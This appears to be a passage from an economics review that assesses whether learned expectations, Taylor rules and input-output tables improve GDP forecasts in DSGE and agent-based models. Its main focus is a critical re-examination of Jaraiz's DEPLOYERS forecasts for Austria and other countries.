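With sticky prices and wages, learning again improved the fit in all three regions. In the full US sample, which starts in 1954, only one of the fifteen comparisons for output growth was significant at the 5 per cent level. It favoured learning for forecasts one quarter ahead in the version without sticky wages. About one such result in fifteen tests is likely by chance. When Holtemöller and Schult used a shorter US sample, no difference was significant for any variable or horizon.

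In the United Kingdom and the euro area, the standard version had smaller errors with learning, but the difference was again not significant. For each region, there are 44 forecasts one quarter ahead and 37 two years ahead. The tests could have missed a real gain of a few per cent, but their results make a large, consistent gain unlikely.

The effect of learning also depended on the other rules in the model. During the crisis, learning combined with the financial accelerator gave the best one-quarter forecasts of euro-area output growth, although they still lagged the downturn. In the United States, both the standard model and the one with the accelerator tracked the downturn less well with learning than with rational expectations. A one-rule comparison therefore measures a rule's effect in one particular model, and adding another rule can change the result.

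| Study | Fit of learning to past data | Forecasts with learning |
|---|---|---|
| Warne, euro area | Better | Usually worse for GDP growth |
| Hommes and colleagues, United States | Better | Learned AR(1) rule better for GDP growth at all horizons; other rules mixed |
| Holtemöller and Schult, three regions | Better in the standard version | Almost no significant differences for output growth |
| Milani and Rajbhandari | Better | Better one step ahead, worse from one year, for the model as a whole |

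Learning improves the fit in every row, but the GDP results are mixed. Warne's study deserves the most weight for a forecaster in Europe because it used data available at the time. The learned AR(1) rule in the US study is closer to the base model. Neither result is strong enough to justify dismissing the other, so the safest conclusion is that learning can increase or reduce GDP errors.

### How far the DSGE results carry over

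In a DSGE model, long-run growth is a parameter, and expectations affect only the fluctuations around it. Hommes and colleagues estimate trend growth at about 0.4 per cent a quarter under all six expectation rules. In the base model, however, the agents' AR(1) rule generates much of the growth. Replacing that rule would change the forecast's trend as well as its fluctuations, so the effect on GDP forecast errors could be considerably larger than in a DSGE model.

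The rest of the base model also cannot adjust to a new expectation rule. Most of its parameters, such as tax rates and input proportions, come from national accounts and input-output tables and would stay the same whatever the agents believed. When economists change the expectations in the Smets-Wouters model, they re-estimate about 35 parameters, and more persistent shocks can make up for less persistent expectations. A poor expectation rule should therefore do more damage in the base model than in Smets-Wouters, and a good one may help more.

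Rational expectations are a less useful benchmark for an agent-based model. A modeller could look for them by giving agents a path for output, simulating the economy many times, replacing the path with the average result, and repeating until the two match. But in the base model, the economy tends to grow at whatever moderate rate agents expect. Many different paths would therefore be consistent with rational expectations, and the modeller would need another way to choose which one to forecast.

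Expectations also have a narrower role in the base model. Its households do not save more now when they expect higher interest rates or lower income next year, whereas in a DSGE model these expectations directly affect consumption and investment. We therefore cannot infer the size of the effect in the base model, or even its direction, from the DSGE studies. But if five learning rules can describe the past better in a DSGE model and still produce different GDP forecasts, a realistic description of expectations is not enough to ensure better forecasts in an agent-based model either.

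None of these studies tests the Taylor rule, which the central bank follows in all versions. The rule's US estimates hardly change with expectations. The response to inflation is 1.51 with both rational expectations and the fixed AR(1) rule, and the smoothing coefficient is 0.86 in one case and 0.91 in the other. Expectations affect policy advice much more. Hommes and colleagues calculate that the central bank's best rule has much less smoothing when people use AR(1) forecasts, because those forecasts already make the interest rate depend on the past.

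### The missing test in the base model

None of the forecast comparisons for Austria, Canada, the euro area, the OECD or the European Union reports the base model's GDP errors with and without learned expectations, or with and without the Taylor rule, while keeping everything else the same. Wiese and colleagues came closest to this design, but the switches they tried control other rules.

The variants in the open-source software change too much at once to show the effect of a single rule. ModelGR changes other equations along with expectations. In ModelCANVAS, Meligrana and colleagues replace both the firms' decisions and the central bank's rule. They write that their method isolates the effect of a modelling change, but in these variants it isolates only the combined effect of each set of changes. They also cite a 2026 chapter by Herbert Dawid, Domenico Delli Gatti, Luca Fierro and Sebastian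 Poledna, *Implications of behavioral rules in agent-based macroeconomics*, but in connection with stylised facts and events such as market crashes, not forecasting.

The software already contains most of what is needed to test the Taylor rule. One example script replaces the rule with a constant interest rate plus random noise and leaves the other agents unchanged. The script is meant to teach programming, and it uses a constant of 2 per cent a quarter and noise with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. To test forecasts, a modeller could remove the noise, set the constant to the interest rate in the starting quarter, and compare the accuracy of the GDP forecasts with that of the original version.

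A modeller could test learned expectations by giving agents a constant growth forecast instead and leaving the trade and government equations unchanged. In the earlier euro-area example, output after three years was about 0.5 per cent lower with the AR(1) rule's fading growth than with constant growth, which gives a rough idea of the difference to expect.

A gap of 0.5 per cent is small compared with the base model's twelve-quarter RMSE of 2.96 per cent. If one version were right on average and the other 0.5 per cent too high, the second would have an RMSE of about 3.00 per cent. Even with perfectly correlated errors, this difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 560 independent forecasts. But if both versions were clearly too high or both clearly too low, the same gap would change the RMSE more. A modeller should therefore report the average error, with its sign,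 as well as the RMSE.

In agent-based models, firms hire whole workers and buyers meet sellers at random, so a tiny change in a rule can send a worker to another firm and alter later events. DSGE models mostly avoid this difficulty. Meligrana and colleagues found that from the second quarter on, the re-estimated expectations amplify even the computer's rounding errors.

Averaging many simulations reduces this noise. Suppose GDP after three years has a standard deviation of 1 per cent across simulations of the same version. With four simulations of each version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, larger than the effect in the example. With 500 of each, the standard error is 0.06 points. Running more simulations does not, however, increase the number of real quarters available for scoring.

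### Agents learned from data and language models

A modeller can let a program learn how people behave instead of writing a forecasting rule. *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, November 2026) does this for households. It trains a program to imitate decisions recorded in data about individual households, a method called behavioural cloning. The simulated households then interact within a conventional economic model. The researchers chose that model's parameters by comparing simulated and actual macroeconomic data.

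The distribution of consumption across simulated households overlapped with the observed distribution by 94.9 per cent, but changes in individual working hours were harder to predict. One-year forecasts for 2024 came within 0.8 per cent of actual output, consumption and productive capital. Sudden turning points, such as the one in 2020, were harder to forecast.

An error below 0.8 per cent is not comparable with the Austrian AR(1) model's one-year RMSE of 1.26 per cent, because the first figure comes from a single year without a sharp turning point and the second covers a decade of forecasts. If an economy that usually grows by 2 per cent a year grew by 2.8 per cent, predicting the usual rate would also give an error of about 0.8 per cent.

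Mi and colleagues list five main findings, but none compares output forecasts with and without the learned households. Such a comparison could replace the learned households with ones that spend a fixed share of their income, as in the base model, and recalibrate the rest of the model. Without that comparison, the good forecast for 2024 could come from the households, the economic model around them, or the calibration.

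Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SOCIOVERSE2*, use language models to generate the decisions of simulated people and firms. Their framework, published in September 2026, separates a simulation into three parts:

behaviour = f(population, environment)

The function f can be a language model, a conventional rule or a mixture of the two. A researcher can change f while keeping the population and environment the same, so the framework is well suited to comparisons that change one rule at a time.

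Two of the seven case studies concern the whole economy. In one, simulated households estimate the consumer confidence index, and in the other, simulated firms estimate the purchasing managers' index, which is based on a survey of businesses. Both are nowcasts, meaning estimates for the current period made before the official figure appears. Forecasters often use these indices to help predict GDP, but none of the seven cases forecasts GDP.

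Language models also make tests on past data less reliable. A model trained on text from 2021 has been exposed to accounts of the 2020 recession, so agents that use it could appear to forecast the recession when they are partly reproducing information from the training data. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by estimating the indices for periods after the language model's knowledge cutoff, when its training data end. A test on quarterly GDP that starts at the cutoff would provide only four observations a year, whereas an AR(1) rule can be re-estimated and scored on decades of old data.

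## A model without expectations or a Taylor rule

No one has published the base model's GDP forecast errors with learned expectations removed. Jaraiz built a separate model, DEPLOYERS, without them and compared its forecasts for Austria with the base model's. That comparison is the main evidence for the claim that learned expectations and the Taylor rule do not improve GDP forecasts.

### Growing an economy from one table

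DEPLOYERS has 32 simulated workers for each of 64 industries, or 2,048 in total. For Austria, each represents about 2,000 real workers. Jaraiz takes almost everything else from one table in FIGARO, a collection of input-output tables that Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, publishes for 46 countries. The table shows what each industry buys from the others, its wages, profits and taxes, and its sales to households, the government, investors and foreign buyers. The only other country data are the size of the labour force and an estimate of the unemployment rate at which inflation stays steady.

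In Jaraiz's model, a worker who notices unmet demand can start a firm, and a firm closes when its wealth falls below zero. Firms combine labour, capital and materials in the proportions in the table and try to hold stock equal to 2.5 months of average sales. Buyers and sellers move their prices up or down by 0.5 per cent a month, and employers and workers do the same with wages. The interest rate never changes.

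Such an economy needs a long burn-in, which the base model avoids. It takes 240 to 300 simulated months, or 20 to 30 minutes on a desktop computer. At first the program subsidises production, so that firms do not fail before they have found suppliers and customers. It then withdraws the subsidies gradually, and the economy runs on its own once three conditions hold together:

- average unemployment over 12 months is at most 1.36 times the steady-inflation rate (6.8 per cent if that rate is 5 per cent);
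- the correction factors for household spending have changed by less than 2 per cent in 12 months;
- the correction factors for government spending have also changed by less than 2 per cent.

Jaraiz reports that the simulated economy then reproduces the table's flows between industries, incomes, government accounts and trade. About 340 firms emerge. In the Austrian simulation, 87.6 per cent of firms have fewer than ten employees, close to the official 87.4 per cent. Jaraiz takes this as a sign that the table contains hidden information about how an economy organises its firms. But the German simulation gives 88.3 per cent, and the official figure is 82.0 per cent. The simulated shares are much closer together than the official ones, so the Austrian match may be partly luck.

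### Turning twelve months into a forecast

After the burn-in, the program simulates 12 more months. Jaraiz values each month's production at constant prices and fits a straight line through the results:

real GDP(t) = a + b·t, for t = 0 to 11

annual growth = 12 × b / a

If the line starts at 100 and rises by 0.2 a month, the forecast is 2.4 per cent growth. A simulation that starts from the 2010 table gives the forecast for 2011, and so on for later years.

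With so few agents, monthly GDP is noisy. The standard deviation of growth across runs is typically 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points. Jaraiz therefore averages 12 runs for each Austrian forecast, which reduces the standard error to 0.2 to 0.4 points. He also discards runs in which GDP or employment collapses.

The simulation uses no data from the forecast year, so the forecasts are out of sample. But nobody could have made them at the time, because a table for 2010 needs data for the whole year and Austria publishes its tables years later. The professional forecasters with whom Jaraiz compares the model published their forecasts for 2011 in autumn 2010.

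### Nine years in Austria

Jaraiz divides the forecast years into five "normal" ones (2011 and 2016 to 2019) and four affected by the euro-area debt crisis (2012 to 2015). The table gives the MAE for annual GDP growth in percentage points. The crisis column can be calculated from the other two.

| Forecaster | Normal years | Crisis years | All nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYERS | 0.42 | 2.22 | 1.22 |
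| Base model, conditional forecasts | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| International Monetary Fund | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

DEPLOYERS has the lowest error in normal years and by far the highest in crisis years, when it predicted growth of roughly 2.5 to 3.2 per cent but the economy grew by 0 to 1.1 per cent. Its forecasts for 2016, 2017 and 2018 missed by 0.04, 0.04 and 0.13 percentage points. Those errors are smaller than the standard error of the simulations, so another 12 runs would probably have been less accurate.

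Jaraiz argues that the model predicts a structural trajectory, meaning the growth the economy could sustain without outside shocks, and that the crisis-year errors measure how much growth the crisis destroyed. This may be partly right, but without a separate estimate of what growth would have been had there been no shock, any forecast that turns out too high could be defended as a correct forecast of the trajectory.

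Jaraiz also writes that DEPLOYERS and professional institutions missed by similar amounts in crisis years, and gives 2013 as the example. All seven institutions in the comparison predicted growth of about 1 per cent that year, but output fell by 0.3 per cent. Their average forecast was wrong by 1.3 points, while DEPLOYERS was wrong by 2.7. Over the four crisis years, the institutions' average forecast missed by about 0.6 points and DEPLOYERS by 2.2.

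The gap looks smaller in a companion paper, *The Free-Market Algorithm* (Jaraiz, 2026), which gives nine-year errors of 0.91 for WIFO, an Austrian research institute, and 1.15 for the European Commission, close to the 1.22 for DEPLOYERS. The year-by-year forecasts in the main paper imply errors of about 0.58 for WIFO and 0.54 for the Commission. The two papers may measure actual growth with different data, but the series would have to differ by more than half a point a year to explain the difference between the Commission's two errors.

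The simplest alternative to DEPLOYERS is to predict 2 per cent growth every year. Jaraiz calculates that this scores 0.54 in normal years, slightly worse than DEPLOYERS, but gives no score for all nine years. The institutional comparison uses different growth figures from the Eurostat series used to score DEPLOYERS. On those figures, the constant forecast scores 0.40 in normal years and about 0.84 over all nine. The averages published for the Eurostat series imply a nine-year score of about 0.95. On either series, the constant forecast clearly beats DEPLOYERS over the full period.

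Repeating the model's average forecast of 2.57 per cent every year would have scored 0.49 in normal years. Letting the forecast change with each new table therefore improved accuracy by only 0.07 points.

### Germany, France and the wider scan

Jaraiz ran the same nine-year test for three more countries, with only two to four runs per forecast. The table compares the model's MAE over all nine years with the MAE from always predicting 2 per cent growth, calculated from the published growth figures.

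| Country | DEPLOYERS | Always 2% | Average forecast | Average actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.22 | 0.84 to 0.95 | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| Sweden | 1.27 | 0.93 | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| Germany | 3.68 | 0.95 | 5.4% | 1.7% |
| France | 4.47 | 0.78 | 3.2% | 1.4% |

For France, Jaraiz reports an MAE of 2.76, which leaves out the extreme forecasts of 11.7 per cent growth in 2017 and a 9.9 per cent fall in 2018. Including them raises it to 4.47. Jaraiz suspects anomalies in the tables for those years. Of the three countries, the model does best for Sweden, with an MAE of 0.80 in seven normal years, but always predicting 2 per cent gives a lower MAE of 0.73 in the same years.

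The forecasts for Germany were too high in all nine years. Only the 2011 forecast was close with four runs, missing by 0.12 points, but with 12 runs it settles at about 5.1 per cent, 1.3 points too high. If these forecasts described a structural trajectory, Germany could have grown by more than 5 per cent a year throughout the decade, which is hard to believe of a mature economy.

Jaraiz attributes the German error to exports, which the model does not link to demand in other countries. However, the model does much better for Austria and Sweden, which are more open to trade than Germany by Jaraiz's measure (49 and 46 per cent, against 35). Simulating Germany alongside France, the Netherlands and Britain barely changed the error, from 3.68 to 3.66, but this was only a partial test of the explanation because the countries did not yet trade with each other during the simulation.

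If each year's table contained information about the next year's growth, the forecasts should rise and fall with actual growth. The correlation between the two is only 0.08 in Sweden and −0.51 in Germany, though nine years are too few for a firm conclusion. The Swedish forecasts vary from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.46 points, which is about the random noise left after averaging four runs, so most of their variation could be unrelated to the tables.

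Jaraiz also forecast 2011 growth for many other countries from their 2010 tables. The 15 published forecasts were nearly exact for Australia (0.03 points too high) and the United Kingdom (0.13), but missed by 6.1 points for Croatia and 8.3 for the Czech Republic. The average error was 2.7 points, compared with 1.6 for predicting 2 per cent for every country. Unlike a constant forecast, the model correctly put China and Indonesia among the fast growers, with forecasts of 6.8 and 5.7 per cent. But it also predicted 5.9 per cent for Belgium and 5.7 for Denmark, which both grew by less than 2.

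### The case for the table

DEPLOYERS has no learned expectations, no Taylor rule and no starting conditions taken from census and business records, and Jaraiz estimates that the base model needs about 183,000 times as many agents and runs. Yet both forecast Austrian growth about as well as professional institutions in normal years. Their common feature is an input-output table in which 64 industries buy from one another in fixed proportions. Jaraiz concludes that in all such models the table must make the forecasts accurate, and the behavioural rules only set it in motion.

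The argument makes some economic sense, because firms rarely change their production methods within a year and households go on buying much the same goods. Fixed proportions also restrict what a simulated economy can do, since no industry can expand without inputs from others. If the table already restricts the economy this much, a more realistic forecasting rule may not improve GDP forecasts by much.

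### Bias and variance

To explain how a model with no estimated parameters could compete with far more detailed ones, Jaraiz uses a standard result in statistics:

average squared error = bias² + variance + variance of unforeseeable shocks

Bias is the amount by which forecasts are too high or too low on average. Variance is how much the forecasts would change if the modeller estimated the coefficients on different data or ran the simulation with different random numbers. Adding coefficients usually reduces bias and increases variance. The invented figures below are in percentage points and assume that unforeseeable shocks have a standard deviation of 1.

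| Model | Bias | Random error in forecast | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing estimated, some simulation noise | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.12 |
| Many estimated coefficients | 0 | 0.7 | 1.22 |
| The same, with four times as much data | 0 | 0.35 | 1.06 |
| Two estimated coefficients | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.02 |

In the first two rows, the model with no estimated parameters has the lower RMSE, although its forecasts are biased. The other model does better once it has enough data. The model with no estimated parameters cannot overfit, but it can still be wrong by the same large amount every year. With a bias of 3.7 points, as for Germany, its RMSE would be about 3.8, much higher than the other model's.

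The argument in the last row is the natural defence of the base model, because Poledna and colleagues kept the agents' rule parsimonious too, with two coefficients for output and two for inflation. As a rough guide, estimating k coefficients from n observations raises the average squared error of a one-step forecast by a proportion k/n. Estimating two coefficients from 56 quarters therefore raises the squared error by 3.6 per cent and the RMSE by less than 2 per cent. Each equation of the Austrian VAR model has nine coefficients, estimated at first on 53 quarters, which raises the RMSE by about 8 per cent. The bias-variance argument is therefore much weaker against learned expectations than against the VAR model, at least at short horizons. Over three years, small estimation errors can add up, as the earlier calculations with the slope showed.

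DEPLOYERS does have parameters, since someone had to choose the 0.5 per cent price step, the 2.5 months of stock and the other constants. Jaraiz (2025), in *Evolutionary Dynamics*, described an earlier version with a price step of 0.2 per cent and five or six country-specific values, including a propensity to consume of 0.55 and 36,000 new firms a year for Austria. In the 2026 version, 12 of the 37 countries tested at first failed to settle on their tables, and changes to the program fixed eight of them. Jaraiz writes that none of the constants was tuned to a particular country or year. But a constant that a modeller picks after seeing simulation results can overfit just as an estimated coefficient can, and it has no standard error to indicate the problem.

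### Simple and complex forecasting methods

Jaraiz supports the argument with Allan Timmermann's 2006 survey of forecast combinations. According to Jaraiz's summary, a simple average of several forecasts often beats a weighted average whose weights are optimal in theory, because those weights must be estimated from limited data. For example, if two forecasters each have an RMSE of 1 and their errors are uncorrelated, the simple average of their forecasts has an RMSE of 0.71. If a few unusual years lead someone to choose weights of 0.8 and 0.2 instead, the RMSE rises to 0.82.

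This result concerns how to combine forecasts and is weak evidence about how much behaviour a simulation should include. Jaraiz also treats the 12 runs of DEPLOYERS as 12 diverse models whose average benefits in the same way. But the runs use the same rules and differ only in their random numbers, so averaging them reduces noise but leaves the bias, as the German forecasts show.

Other research supports simple methods more broadly. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong reviewed 32 papers in 2015 and found none in which the balance of evidence favoured complexity. In the 25 that gave figures, complex methods had errors 27 per cent larger on average. But they defined a simple method as one that its users can understand. By that definition an AR(1) model is simple and DEPLOYERS, whose 2025 version already had about 20,000 lines of code, is not.

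Large forecasting competitions suggest that whether machine learning beats simpler statistical methods depends on how much data there is. In the M4 competition of 2018, which used 100,000 time series, combinations of mostly standard statistical methods did very well, and the six pure machine-learning entries all did worse than a simple combination of three standard methods. The winner combined statistical methods with machine learning. In the next competition, in 2020, entrants forecast sales of thousands of related products at Walmart, and machine-learning methods won. A forecaster of Austrian GDP has only about a hundred quarters of comparable data, which is a good reason to estimate only a few rules and keep them as short as the AR(1) rule.

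### Does the shared table explain the shared accuracy?

The comparison covers too few years to rank DEPLOYERS and the base model. Over the five normal years, DEPLOYERS' error was smaller by an average of 0.18 points. But the standard error of its average error is about 0.23 points, because its 2019 forecast was wrong by 1.18 points while three others were almost exact.

Jaraiz chose the normal years afterwards, based on documented events, and concedes that a forecaster could not have known in advance which years would be normal. The classification is also debatable. Jaraiz counts 2014 and 2015 as crisis-affected in Austria but normal in Sweden. For Germany, Jaraiz links every year from 2016 to 2019 to some disturbance, such as new car-emission tests or the US-China trade war, although all four count as normal in Austria. Moving just 2015 into Austria's normal group would raise DEPLOYERS'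 MAE for that group from 0.42 to 0.69.

The base model's conditional forecasts also used actual trade and government consumption, which probably explains much of their advantage in the crisis years, as Jaraiz acknowledges. The base model's unconditional forecasts would be a fairer comparison, but Jaraiz gives no annual errors for them.

A more basic difficulty with using these forecasts to judge the two behavioural rules is that neither model in Jaraiz's comparison had a working Taylor rule or used the plain AR(1) rule. In the conditional exercise, the interest rate was constant and agents used an extended forecasting rule that included trade and government consumption. A fixed interest rate probably does little harm to a one-year forecast, but we cannot confirm that from these scores.

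DEPLOYERS is not entirely free of expectations either. Its firms estimate demand by exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.02. In the usual form of this method,

new estimate = 0.98 × old estimate + 0.02 × latest demand

If demand jumps from 100 to 110, the estimate rises to 100.2 at the first update and takes about 34 updates to get halfway to 110. This is a slow version of the adaptive rule that some people followed in the laboratory experiments. The firms use the past to judge what they will sell, but they do not forecast economy-wide growth or re-estimate any coefficients, so the model has no learned expectations.

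Jaraiz calls the treatment of firms the most consequential difference between the models, but incorrectly writes that in the base model every firm survives the whole simulation and no new ones enter. A new firm there replaces each one that goes bankrupt. Wiese and colleagues kept this rule in their model, where the replacement enters the same sector. The number of firms does stay constant, though, and unmet demand does not attract new ones. If demand for restaurant meals rises by 10 per cent, workers in DEPLOYERS can open new restaurants, while in the base model the existing ones have to expand.

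The two models therefore differ in much more than expectations, and their scores could be similar because the effects of these differences cancel out. Besides sharing an input-output table, both tend to predict moderate, fairly steady growth for a country like Austria, and in a normal year almost any such forecast comes close. The AR(1) model forecasts Austrian GDP about as well as the base model without using an input-output table, so the two models' similar accuracy does not show that the table is responsible.

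### What sets the growth rate

An input-output table is a snapshot of one year, so it does not contain a growth rate. The standard calculation, which goes back to the economist Wassily Leontief, is

output = (I − A)⁻¹ × final demand

where A is the matrix of input proportions and I the identity matrix. If final demand rises by 2 per cent for every product, output rises by 2 per cent in every industry, whatever numbers A contains. The table determines how an increase in demand spreads between industries. Something else has to determine how large the increase is.

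In the base model, much of that comes from the learned AR(1) rule, whereas in DEPLOYERS it comes largely from household wealth. Jaraiz traces the upward bias to a feedback loop in which households buy durable assets such as housing, count them as wealth, and therefore spend more. The extra growth lasts until depreciation offsets the purchases. A spending limit for each country can weaken the loop and reduce the bias in some years, but the best limit changes with economic conditions. Changing one behavioural parameter therefore changes the GDP forecast even when the table stays the same, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the table matters and behaviour hardly does.

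Jaraiz's simulation of the pandemic in Austria gives a better idea of what the table contributes. Jaraiz supplied the model with 19 months of restrictions, including a separate limit on working capacity for each industry, along with disruptions to trade and subsidies for short-time work. When restaurants closed, they ordered less food and fewer laundry services, and their laid-off staff spent less elsewhere. Simulated GDP fell by 4.6 per cent in the first year, compared with an actual fall of 6.6 per cent. In the second year it rose by 13.5 per cent, compared with an actual rise of 4.6 per cent, as new firms rushed to meet unfilled demand. After two years, simulated GDP was about 7 per cent above its starting level and actual GDP about 1 per cent below. The links between industries passed on the shutdown reasonably well, but the rules for firms and households produced far too strong a recovery.

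Jaraiz could test the table directly, and with little effort, by giving DEPLOYERS the 2010 table for all nine years, or by combining Austria's totals with another country's input proportions, and checking whether the forecasts get worse. To test expectations, Jaraiz could add a learned growth forecast to the firms' rules and change nothing else. Jaraiz already suggests that learned expectations might make DEPLOYERS more accurate, which is in some tension with the conclusion that they do not help the base model.
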